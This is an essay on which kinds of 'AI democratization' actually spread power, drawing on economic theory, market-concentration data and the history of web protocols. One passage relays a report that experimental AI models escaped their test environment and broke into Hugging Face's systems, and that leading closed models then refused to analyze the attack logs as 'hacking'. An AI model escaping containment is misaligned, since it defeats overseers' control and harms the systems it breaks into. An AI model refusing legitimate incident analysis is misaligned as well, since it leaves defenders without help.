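# Which kinds of AI democratization actually reduce concentration of power

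## What democratizing AI can mean, and what it takes to spread power

Companies and researchers use the phrase "democratizing AI" for several aims. Some mean that more people should be able to use AI systems. Others mean that more people should build them, share in the money made from them, or influence decisions about them. Microsoft was using the phrase by 2016 for a plan to put AI features into every application, and newer companies such as Stability AI and Hugging Face later adopted it.

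AI can spread widely without making power less concentrated, although the word "democratization" suggests that power will end up in more hands. Here, power is concentrated when a few actors can decide what others may do, and those others cannot easily check, replace or leave them. For example, a billion people can use an AI service on terms that one company sets and can change at any time.

### Four meanings

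*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorts the aims of AI democratization into four kinds, based mainly on how AI companies talk about it. Democratization of use means making AI systems available to many people. Stability AI, for example, advertised its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a model that would let billions of people make art within seconds. Democratization of development means enabling many people and organizations to build, modify or study AI systems. For example, more than a thousand volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, with coordination from Hugging Face and money from the French government.

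Democratization of profits spreads the income and wealth that AI produces. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI firms would bind themselves in advance to give away a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded a large fraction of world economic output, such as 1%. Democratization of governance gives affected people influence over decisions about AI. Meta has tried something like it by putting hard policy questions to representative groups of people, first in pilots and later almost worldwide.

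These aims can conflict. For example, few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running a drug-discovery model themselves, and someone could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. A public that understood this might vote to restrict the model to licensed laboratories. The vote would democratize governance but shut most people out of use and development. Seger and colleagues point out that the public could still share in the benefits, because the medicines could reach everyone.

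They conclude that democratizing use, development or profits is a matter of access or distribution, and that none of these is good in itself. Each can do harm, and its value depends on whether it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. Democratic governance is the way to find out whether it does, so where a democratic decision would limit access, governance "takes precedence over the others". They suggest that people who only mean that something should be available to everyone say "broad accessibility" instead.

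Stability AI's open release of Stable Diffusion shows that access to AI can widen without democratic control over it. Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?*, notes that the company's chief executive defended the release as a way to avoid having an unelected entity in control of the technology. Yet the company alone decided that everyone should have the model, which people could also use to fake damaging images of real people.

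The claim that governance takes precedence is about legitimacy, and it does not settle who ends up with more power. A fair, democratic vote could give one licensed firm sole control of a dangerous model. Whether power became more concentrated would then depend on whether voters could inspect the firm, overrule it or give the license to someone else.

### A freedom to use and a power over use

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers. A freedom lets a person do something, while a power lets a person change what other people may or must do. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, each user gains the freedom to use it as they like but no power over how others use it. The developer had that power in practice when people used the model on its servers, because it could set rules for all of them.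 Publication mostly removes this power instead of passing it to the public. Shevlane argues that to distribute it, a society has to put the developer's decisions about access inside a wider system of governance.

He also doubts that a freedom everyone holds will benefit everyone equally. Making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to arrest people, because the legal authority to use them stays with the police. Many AI tools may similarly favor actors who already have authority, data or money. For example, an employee cannot simply use a worker-surveillance system to monitor the boss.

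Shevlane's chapter defends keeping models on the developer's servers and letting people use them remotely, and he raises these arguments to answer the charge that this centralizes power. With the argument from Hohfeld, he answers only part of the charge. Hohfeld's scheme also includes immunity, or protection against other people's powers, which Shevlane does not use. Somebody with a working copy of a model has something close to an immunity in practice, because the developer cannot withdraw the copy, raise its price or change what it will do. The copy gives its holder no power over anybody else, but it does free them from the developer's control, and being able to leave helps make power less concentrated. The handcuffs argument is harder to answer, since independence from the developer is little help against an employer or a police force that has the same tool.

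### Four questions for any measure

These arguments suggest a working test of four questions for anything called democratization. Neither Seger nor Shevlane proposed the test in this form.

1. What does the measure transfer: use of a system, the means to build one, money, or authority over decisions?
2. Can whoever granted it take it back?
3. Does it work without an incumbent's complementary assets, meaning the things a technology needs in order to be useful or earn money, such as computing power or a route to customers?
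4. Does it give people a say over other people's decisions?

Two early releases show how the answers can differ. OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets one program call on another over a network. Users gained the model's abilities, but OpenAI approved them, sorted their purposes into safe, forbidden and case-by-case, watched what they did, and could block them or change the rules. The service ran on computers that users did not control, and it gave them no say over decisions made by OpenAI or anyone else. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a file that people could download and run on an ordinary consumer's graphics chip, and the company could not recall it. Stable Diffusion therefore did far better than GPT-3 on the second and third questions. It did no better on the fourth, because people who downloaded the model got no vote on what others made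 with it or on what Stability AI released next.

A permanent transfer is not always better than a reversible one. Shevlane stresses that developers are bad at forecasting a technology's effects. A developer who has shared a model and then reconsiders cannot take it back. This protects users from the developer, but it also prevents anyone, including a legislature, from correcting a mistake. The stated terms of a release are also a poor guide to whether it is reversible. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked a week later.

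### The layers of AI supply

The answer to the third question depends on who controls what an AI system needs. Suppose a lawyer asks a drafting program to summarize a contract. The program is an application whose maker probably did not train the model inside it, and pays a model developer for each request. The model runs on specialized chips, designed by Nvidia or one of a few other firms, in a data center, often one owned by a cloud company that rents out computing power. The application also needs distribution, meaning the app stores, default settings, cloud catalogs and model hubs through which products reach users.

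The five layers are chips, clouds, models, distribution and applications. Some companies work in several of them. Google designs chips, owns data centers, rents out part of them and trains its own models. The large cloud companies also host APIs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. The same company can therefore supply those two developers with computing power and give them a route to customers.

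Competition varies a good deal from layer to layer. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in *2025*, the yearly business survey of the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, that start-ups took 63% of AI application revenue, up from 36% a year earlier. Established firms still held 56% of the market for AI infrastructure. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives Amazon 28% and Microsoft 20% of the market for all cloud services. A start-up that wins customers from an older software company may still have to buy its model from one of a handful of sellers.

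### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their share alone would. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.3 for a market at 3,000.

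An often-repeated figure for sales of model access is that three providers account for 88% of business use. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) repeated it in September. The article argues for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and its author works for Reflection, a company that develops them. The figure comes from Tully and colleagues, who surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at US companies in November 2025 and asked how their work was divided among models. They weighted the answers by company size and checked them against published accounts where they could. They estimated that 40% of the dollars spent through APIs went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google. Those shares put the index between roughly 2,770 and 2,910, depending on how the other 12% was split.

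The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, the largest seller, and an employee of a would-be competitor used it to argue against relying on closed models. The figure could still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for other measurements, and it is now out of date.

In *2026* (2026), published on November 3, Menlo Ventures put yearly business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the level of a year before. Anthropic now has 55% of API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！三巨头占据近七成美国市场，美国89%开源模型支出流向中国企业* (岳, 2026). Together they have 95%, and the index is just under 4,100, about the same as for two and a half equal firms. The sample was again American, with nearly 400 decision-makers, so some of the change since 2025 may be noise.

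Other surveys put the companies in a different order. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* describes a poll by the investment firm a16z of 100 chief information officers at very large companies, in which OpenAI had 56% of spending on models. That share alone adds 3,136 to the index. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, counted companies instead of dollars. Of 162 businesses that named a main platform for running AI agents in August 2026, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic, which would put the index at about 1,800 before adding the remaining firms. So it is uncertain which company leads, and how concentrated the market looks depends on whether one counts spending or customers. Both estimates based on spending still put the index close to or well above that of the four-firm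 example.

Ownership of compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI models, is easier to measure, though the figures are still estimates. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had around a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent.

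AI developers don't always own the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic 1.2 million. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's total.

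### What market shares leave out

Spending figures can exaggerate dependence on closed models. 岳 reports that open models handled 19% of the text that US businesses processed with AI in September 2026 but earned only 4% of the money, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.70 for closed models. An index based on spending gives little weight to a cheap alternative, even when many customers could switch to it.

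More often, the index understates how concentrated power is. Google holds a quarter of compute and the other four large owners together hold 46%, so the index for compute is at least about 1,150, which makes compute look far less concentrated than the market for models. But the index uses only market shares and treats each layer as a separate market of independent firms, so it misses the ties between them. Anthropic, for example, competes with Google in selling models but rents much of its compute from Google. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, reports that large technology companies also held growing, though not controlling, stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

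The index also leaves out control over access. According to the World Economic Forum article, experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face's staff tried to use the leading closed models to reconstruct the attack, but the models refused to analyze the logs because their safety rules treated the work as hacking. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The account comes from an advocate of open-weight models, but it illustrates a real gap in the index, because having several competing sellers doesn't help a customer if they all refuse the same request.

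The index also covers only buyers and sellers. It leaves out the employee under surveillance in Shevlane's example, who would gain little if the employer could choose among ten suppliers instead of three. It leaves out governments too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Even if ten equal companies owned the American share, all those data centers would still be subject to orders from the US government.

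## Why opening one layer of a technology can enrich the owner of the next

An invention rarely earns money by itself. An AI model needs compute to run on and a way to reach customers, just as a new drug needs factories and a sales force. When a company gives its model away, users still have to pay for compute, and whoever owns the compute may be able to charge more. Economists explained this general pattern long before AI models existed.

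### Who profits from an invention

David Teece's 1986 paper "Profiting from Technological Innovation" explains why inventors often lose to firms that arrive later. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, opens with the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. EMI lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. The failure of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover in 1979, the same year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. The scanner required more training and servicing than hospitals were used to, and EMI could not provide them. Its competitors General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could take EMI's machine apart and copy its essential features.

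Teece's explanation rests on how easily others can copy the invention and who owns the complementary assets. Ease of copying depends on the technology and the law. Coca-Cola can keep its formula secret, but nobody could keep rivals from using the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving optimization problems. Some complementary assets are generic. Many factories can make running shoes, for example, so a designer can choose among them. Others are specialized, like the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine.

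If an invention is hard to copy, the inventor has time to rent, build or buy whatever else it needs. If it is easy to copy and depends on specialized assets, the owners of those assets have more bargaining power. Teece writes that in the rare case where they hold an airtight monopoly, they could conceivably get all the profit. Customers should do best when an invention is easy to copy and needs only generic assets, because then nobody can charge much more than cost. People who favor open technology usually hope for this outcome.

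Complementary assets matter little while several designs are still competing and production is small. Once one design wins, firms compete on price and volume, and access to factories and distribution becomes critical. An open technology could therefore look widely dispersed for years before its complementary assets begin to determine who profits.

Publishing a model's weights makes the model easy to copy. A developer that keeps its weights secret is in a better position, and Teece's theory suggests it can safely rent compute as long as several suppliers compete to provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute and still lead most estimates of business spending on models. This fits the theory, although high sales do not guarantee high profits.

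### Making other people's products cheap

EMI did not want rivals to copy its scanner, but a firm may gain when a product becomes easy to copy if the firm sells what people need to go with the product. Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, described this strategy in his essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, and a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as when cheaper flights to Miami fill more hotel rooms there. When many firms sell indistinguishable goods, the price falls to the lowest level sellers can sustain, which Spolsky calls the commodity price. He therefore concludes, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." *Laws of Tech*, a later account of the strategy, suggests that he probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro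 and Hal Varian.

When IBM opened the hardware of its personal computer, much of the gain went to Microsoft, which owned the next layer, the operating system. IBM built the PC from standard parts and published the interfaces between them so that other companies would make cheap memory cards and printers for it. Compaq and many others used the same documents to copy the whole computer legally. Microsoft had supplied the operating system under a license that left it free to sell to IBM's competitors, and it did. Competition lowered the price of PCs, so more people bought them, and those machines needed an operating system.

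Spolsky uses the same reasoning to explain why large companies paid for open-source software. IBM was turning into a consulting business, and free software left its customers more to spend on consultants. Sun and HP sold computers, so they paid programmers to work on Gnome, a free desktop interface. These are guesses about motives, and Spolsky admits that some are shaky, especially his account of why Netscape opened its browser. He also thinks Sun got the strategy wrong when it promoted Java, a programming language that let the same program run on any computer, because this made Sun's own hardware easier to replace.

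Making a product free does not make it a commodity if switching to it is hard. Spolsky could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it worked, but people who were used to Microsoft Office found it hard to switch to StarOffice, even though it was free.

By this logic, sellers of chips and hosting should like open models. Amazon and AMD signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter arguing that open-weight models strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI. Their financial interest does not make the argument wrong. A company that opens a model to sell hosting may still leave users better off if other companies can host the model too.

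### A worked example

Suppose a user values an AI service at 10, and the compute to run it costs 3. The service creates a gain of 7, and the question is who gets it.

| The model | Who can host it | Price the user pays | Model owner keeps | Host keeps | User keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Several competing hosts | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | Several competing hosts | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Open | One host | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
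| Open | One host, but the user can run the model alone for 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

When the model is closed and hosts compete, no host can charge more than 3 for its own part, and the model owner can take the remaining 7 as a license fee. Opening the model removes the fee. If hosts compete, the price falls to 3 and the user saves 7, but if there is only one host, it can charge the full 10.

If a closed model had only one possible host, the owner and the host would bargain over the 7 in profit. An even split would give each of them 3.5. If the owner then opened the model, the host would no longer need the owner's permission and could keep all 7, doubling its profit, while the user would still pay 10.

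The result changes if the user can run the model alone. The most the host can then charge is the lesser of what the service is worth to the user and what running the model alone would cost. If running it alone costs 6, the host can't charge more than 6 without losing the customer. Each further drop of 1 in that cost, down to the host's own cost of 3, moves 1 from the host to the user, even if the user never leaves. A user who pays 6 and could run the model for 6 also loses nothing by leaving, so the host can't easily impose other unwelcome terms.

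*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and hosts and handles just under 1% of the market. Open models cost about 84% less than closed ones, a difference Nagle and Yue attribute to competition among the companies that host them. Open models typically matched the best closed models on benchmarks within three to six months, yet closed models still processed 80% of the text and earned more than 95% of the revenue. The 2026 Menlo Ventures survey found almost the same split among American businesses.

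Nagle and Yue estimate that users could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and better. They extrapolated from a small part of the market and compared models only on price and benchmark scores. Customers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as the expense and effort of switching, trust in a supplier or unease about foreign models, and the data cannot separate these reasons. Still, customers clearly do not leave closed models for cheaper ones as quickly as the example would suggest.

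### What the example leaves out

Real hosts are not interchangeable, unlike those in the example. Measurements in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) show that companies serving the same open model can differ widely in quality, speed and availability, and that these differences change over time. Large hosts may also have an advantage, since *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that leading firms' services often include optimizations and large-scale computing improvements that smaller firms can't reproduce with an open model.

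A powerful host can do more than raise prices, especially if it sells its own applications. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes how a provider could put a competitor's requests further back in the queue, which can ruin a product such as a voice assistant, or restrict the competitor's access to certain features. This would be foreclosure even if the published price were the same for everyone. Outsiders would find such treatment hard to detect, and the provider could blame limited capacity or safety rules.

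High profits attract competitors, so a single host that keeps 7 may not stay the only host for long. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of processing text with language models fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, but flagship prices did not fall steadily. The paper also reports that the market's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That decline may not last, because Menlo Ventures' surveys of American businesses imply that concentration rose again between 2025 and 2026.

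But economies of scale favor concentration. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a billion-dollar training run adds $10 per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $1,000 for one with a million. A company can also use the same model in many products, an economy of scope. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find fierce competition among the leading developers but expect these economies to increase concentration. They worry about market tipping, in which one firm's lead keeps growing until it has most of the market. According to *AI monopolies*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the study, they also expect AI developers to have stronger reasons to combine with chip makers, data owners and sellers of consumer products.

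Publishing a model's weights removes one of these barriers, because a new host does not have to pay for training. Large data center operators still benefit from economies of scale. Publishing the weights also does not fund the next model, so competing hosts may continue to depend on whichever company is willing to train one and give it away.

The example has no network effects either, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. If a service improves by learning from its users, the largest host may pull ahead of others that run the same model, because the published copy includes the results of earlier training but not the new data from that host's users.

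### Old advantages in a new industry

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's theory to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They think leading developers can protect their models for a while through secrecy and hard-to-teach skills, but expect knowledge to leak as engineers change jobs. They still expect a few firms to dominate because of six complementary assets: compute, the ability to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and improvement through user feedback. New companies would mostly build applications on models those firms control.

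They argue that technical openness and competition are only weakly connected. For instance, patents on synthetic insulin formulations expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

After Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, developers produced a stream of new models within a month. By the end of the year, 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on LLaMA or its direct descendants. The leading closed models still continued to spread, which Azoulay and colleagues see as a sign that complementary assets may remain an advantage after secrecy is lost. However, the closed models were also better at the time, so the leak doesn't establish how much of their success came from complementary assets.

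They thought the best hope for an open AI industry might be a "rogue" technology giant that opened its models to weaken other giants. Such a firm could sell services around the models, attract researchers and use outsiders' improvements. They had Meta in mind, and they doubted that the arrangement would last. Even while it lasted, a free model would reduce what competitors could earn from models and push start-ups toward applications. The giant could also change its terms later, as Google sometimes has with Android.

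The doubt about Meta proved justified. It released Llama weights widely through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025, revised version). By then, other companies were releasing model weights. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Openness therefore depended less on one firm's goodwill than Azoulay and colleagues had feared. Alibaba also fits their account of why companies release weights, because it charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud.

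### Models of when firms open up

Xu and colleagues use mathematics to study the decision to open an AI model. In their setup, an established developer sells access to its model to a company that adapts it and offers an application to the public. The developer sets a high or low fee and decides how much technical material to publish. In a second period, a rival developer arrives, and the application company can switch to it.

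Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, which increases use. It also makes a rival's model cheaper to adapt later, because the application company can reuse the published tools and methods. But what the company learns from experience only helps with the first developer's model. If Q is the amount of work the company puts into adaptation in the first period, k is how much it learns from the resulting use, and η is the developer's openness, the company stays with the first developer when kQ ≥ η. This means that what it has learned about the old model saves at least as much as the published material saves on the new one.

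Xu and colleagues describe three possible strategies for the developer. When learning is weak, the developer opens fully, charges the high fee and lets the customer go (Harvest). When learning is stronger, it still charges the high fee but publishes less, to make leaving harder (Defend). When learning is very strong, it charges the low fee and publishes more again (Dominate). The low fee encourages use, and the experience customers build up keeps them from leaving. Customers can therefore be locked in to a product that is cheap and fairly open.

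A law requiring full openness can backfire in this model. A developer that would have chosen Dominate can no longer hold on to the customer, so it raises its fee while it can. If the harm from the higher fee outweighs the later benefit of easier switching, total welfare falls, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The trap seems to need rather special conditions. With the values they use to illustrate it, k can range from 0 to about 0.267, and the trap appears only above about 0.257. Nobody has measured k for real companies, so these numbers only show how narrow the trap can be. The trap can also disappear if experience with one model helps with another.

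Xu and colleagues also consider a merger between the developer and the application company. The merged firm opens its model fully because its own application cannot switch to the rival, which loses this customer completely. When learning is strong, the merger benefits consumers, since the fee between the two companies disappears and the application improves. But the paper's welfare measure adds up everyone's gains without counting control, so a merger can raise welfare while leaving one firm harder to replace.

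A small subsidy for the application company's use of AI can similarly backfire, leading a developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less.

The economic model assumes that the developer controls both the published material and the price of the hosted service. It therefore leaves out competition between independent hosts running the same AI model, which gave the user 7 in the worked example. It also assumes that the two developers' AI models are about equally capable. Its results apply best to companies like Alibaba that release an AI model and sell hosting for it, and only where customers prefer the developer's own service.

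Other work disagrees about which companies have reason to open their models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, describe a 2025 theory by Leisten in which openness is profitable if the company earns enough from complementary services such as hosting. This is close to Spolsky's reasoning. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), the benefit comes instead from improvements that outsiders contribute. Small firms with few compatible applications stay closed because they need the immediate revenue, while firms that dominate those applications gain little because outsiders' contributions are small compared with their own resources. So a dominant firm has reason to open its model if it mainly wants to sell complementary services, but not if it mainly wants outsiders to improve the model.

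Jamison and Yu estimated the benefits of openness using data from Hugging Face and found that immediate returns covered less than half the cost. They conclude that companies expect to earn the rest later, as outside developers' work helps the companies improve their next models and attract more users. The estimate relies on assumptions about costs, which the companies do not publish. If the estimate is right, many open releases are investments in a future market position, and a company may stop releasing models openly once it has that position or gives up on it.

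Openness can still hurt powerful firms. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The study finds that this price pressure falls mainly on models and less on distribution, private data and customer relationships. A company that earns most of its money by selling access to models is therefore more exposed than one that also owns those assets.

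### Conditions to test against history

Taken together, the theory and the models suggest five conditions that decide whether opening a technology spreads power or entrenches incumbents.

1. Openness should disperse power when several independent firms sell whatever the technology still needs, at prices close to cost. It should entrench incumbents when one or a few firms control a complementary asset that others can't easily build.
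2. It should disperse power when users, alone or in small groups, can run the technology themselves for about what a large provider charges. The more expensive this is, the more a provider can demand.
3. It should disperse power when users can take their data, contacts, add-ons and skills with them to another provider. If these work with only one provider, an open technology can still lock people in.
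4. It should disperse power when outsiders can pay for and build the next version without the original sponsor. Otherwise the sponsor can close later versions, and the old copies lose value as the technology advances.
5. It should disperse power when it opens the layer from which an incumbent gets its control. It should entrench an incumbent that earns its money elsewhere, particularly if its rivals live by selling the layer that has become free.

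A fair test needs a long history, because complementary assets may matter little until one design has won. It also needs to examine who controlled the neighboring layers before the technology was opened, since those firms might have become dominant anyway. The list would be wrong or incomplete if power recentralized even though users could cheaply run the technology themselves and take everything with them when they left. It would also be wrong or incomplete if one firm controlled something that all users of an open technology needed, yet those users kept good alternatives for decades.

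## The web: open protocols and concentrated services

The internet's main protocols, the published rules computers use to exchange data, have been open for decades, so they are a good test of these conditions. TCP/IP breaks data into packets and moves them between machines. HTTP lets a browser ask a server for a page, HTML describes what is on the page, and SMTP carries email between servers. Anyone may write software that follows these rules without paying a fee or signing a contract.

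As a result, nobody could refuse a new site or service. Someone who wanted to sell books online in 1996 needed a connection, a domain name and a computer, but not the approval of a browser maker or another bookshop. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518) uses the common term "permissionless innovation" for this. It belongs to the series in which internet engineers publish their standards, but it gives only its author's views.

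In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski recalls that telecom and computing companies had every incentive to make the internet a closed system. Konwinski credits its openness to decisions by particular people, including Vint Cerf, who helped develop the protocols that connect networks, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web.

But these protocols only covered moving and displaying information. They had no rules for finding a page, keeping a list of friends, blocking junk mail or paying a writer. Companies built those services on top of the protocols and ended up with most of the control.

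### Traffic and hosting

Internet traffic became concentrated in fewer networks between 2007 and 2009, according to measurements by the network researcher Craig Labovitz. Each network is run by a single organization, such as an internet provider, a university or a large website. According to his slides (Labovitz, 2010), thousands of networks supplied half of all content in 2007, but by 2009, 150 networks accounted for half of all traffic. Google was not among the ten largest sources and carriers of traffic in 2007, but was third in 2009, with 5.2%. *Google Now Largest Source Of Internet Traffic* (Claburn, 2009) gave slightly different figures from the same research, with about 15,000 networks accounting for half of traffic in 2007 and 100 networks accounting for 60% in 2009.

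Ten years later, *Internet Traffic 2009-2019* (Labovitz, 2019) used data from 32 internet providers and content companies. By 2018, 90% of consumer traffic came through content delivery networks, which keep copies of popular files on servers close to users. Netflix and Google had the largest in-house networks. About ten sources dominated traffic in each of North America, Europe and Asia, though the ten differed by region. At several North American providers, fewer than 500 of about 800,000 routes (blocks of internet addresses) accounted for most of the traffic. One company can have many routes, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 2009 figure of 150 networks. The results were preliminary and skewed toward North America.

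Traffic is a poor measure of power, however. Netflix accounts for a lot of traffic because an hour of video uses far more data than a day's email, but it cannot keep a new site off the internet. Hosting companies have more power to do that. A small site can serve its own pages, but Nottingham notes that a content delivery network can do it for a fraction of the cost. Many sites also rent their servers, and Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) attributes about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capability to three companies.

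How much this matters depends on how easily a customer can move to another provider. Nottingham points out that many cloud companies offer similar services, so a customer can switch or use two at once. A site made of ordinary files can move in an afternoon, but an application that relies on one cloud's own database and login system may need months of rewriting, even though it reaches its users over open protocols.

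### Email

Email started out more dispersed than most services. To deliver a message, the sender's server looks up the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) in a public directory, finds the name of the server that accepts mail for that domain, and connects to it. Anyone can run a mail server with free software.

In practice, most organizations pay another company to handle their email. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) developed a more reliable way to identify which companies handle a domain's mail. They found that a handful of mail providers and hosting companies had a dominant role that grew over four years. The study covered hundreds of thousands of domains between 2017 and 2021, according to a summary from the researchers' university, *Who's Got Your Mail? Google and Microsoft, Mostly* (Patringenaru, 2021). Google and Microsoft led everywhere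 except China and Russia.

Google handled mail for 41.1% of the million most popular domains and Microsoft for 19.6%, according to a 2023 count by Jan Schaumann. Together with the smaller shares listed, these give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,100, roughly half its level for American businesses' spending on AI models. The true concentration may be higher, because many organizations put a separate filtering company in front of their mailboxes. *Who reads your email?* (2023), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, names Proofpoint and Barracuda as popular choices. A domain that appears to use Proofpoint may keep its mail with Google or Microsoft. Filtering is also fairly concentrated. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that 13% of the thousand most popular domains used one of two filtering services.

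Spam explains much of the shift. SMTP lets any server send mail to any other, which spammers exploited. Mail providers now expect senders to prove who they are. With SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and with DMARC it publishes a policy for handling messages that fail the checks. *The state of email infrastructure* (2026) surveyed the million most popular domains in January 2026. About 660,000 could receive mail, 616,000 published an SPF list and 431,000 had a DMARC policy.

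Even a sender who sets all this up correctly can end up in the spam folder. Nottingham explains that each large provider filters mail in its own way, and the operator of a small server has little recourse if a provider treats its mail as spam. Suppose a ten-person firm runs its own server and Google's filters start to reject its messages. By Schaumann's count, the firm can no longer reach about two-fifths of popular domains. If the firm blocked Google in return, Google's customers would lose only ten correspondents. Many small organizations avoid the risk by using Google or Microsoft for their email, which makes the imbalance worse for the rest.

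This happened even though the protocol stayed open. Running a server independently became more expensive, so the second condition, that users can cheaply run the technology themselves, no longer held.

However, a company that owns its domain can switch email providers and keep its addresses by changing one entry in the public directory. A person whose address ends in gmail.com cannot do this. Google and Microsoft therefore have less power over customers with their own domains than one would expect from their large share of the email market.

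### Chat and social networks

Chat also had an open standard, XMPP, which lets people on different companies' servers talk to each other. Google launched Google Talk in 2005 using XMPP, and from 2006 its users could exchange messages with people on outside servers, much as a Gmail user can write to a Yahoo address. In 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, which did not connect to outside servers, and moved its users there. People who ran their own XMPP servers still had working software and an open standard, but they could no longer chat with friends who had moved to Hangouts.

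The standard could not prevent this because connecting to other servers was voluntary. Nottingham writes, without naming Google, that many of the largest XMPP services don't connect to others and that some operators deliberately kept their users inside a single service.

Leaving the standard did not make Google powerful in chat. WhatsApp and other closed services became more popular, and Google eventually shut Hangouts down as well. But the case suggests that a large firm can safely leave a standard when most of its users' contacts are already on its own service, because few users will notice. Google could not do the same with email, because its users would be unable to email anyone who uses another provider.

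Social networks were mostly closed from the start. The web had no standard for a friend list, so each company kept its own, and a new network with better software still lacked users' existing connections. Nottingham adds that large sites secured legal bans on connecting to their services without permission, which made switching harder. Engineers wrote open specifications for sharing social posts, but commercial networks did not use them to connect to one another.

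A company can also buy a network that its users might otherwise have switched to. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost, and business groups have urged an appeals court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

### Search and paid defaults

Search is a harder case for the five conditions. Users can switch search engines by going to another web address, and they lose almost nothing when they do. Competition worked at first. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, recounts that Google entered a field that already had AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos in the late 1990s, and won because it had better results. But no later company has displaced Google in the same way.

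Part of the reason is that Google paid Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make its search engine the default, the one a phone or browser uses unless its owner changes the setting. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. As Teece's theory would predict, Apple could claim a share of Google's profits because it controlled a route to customers.

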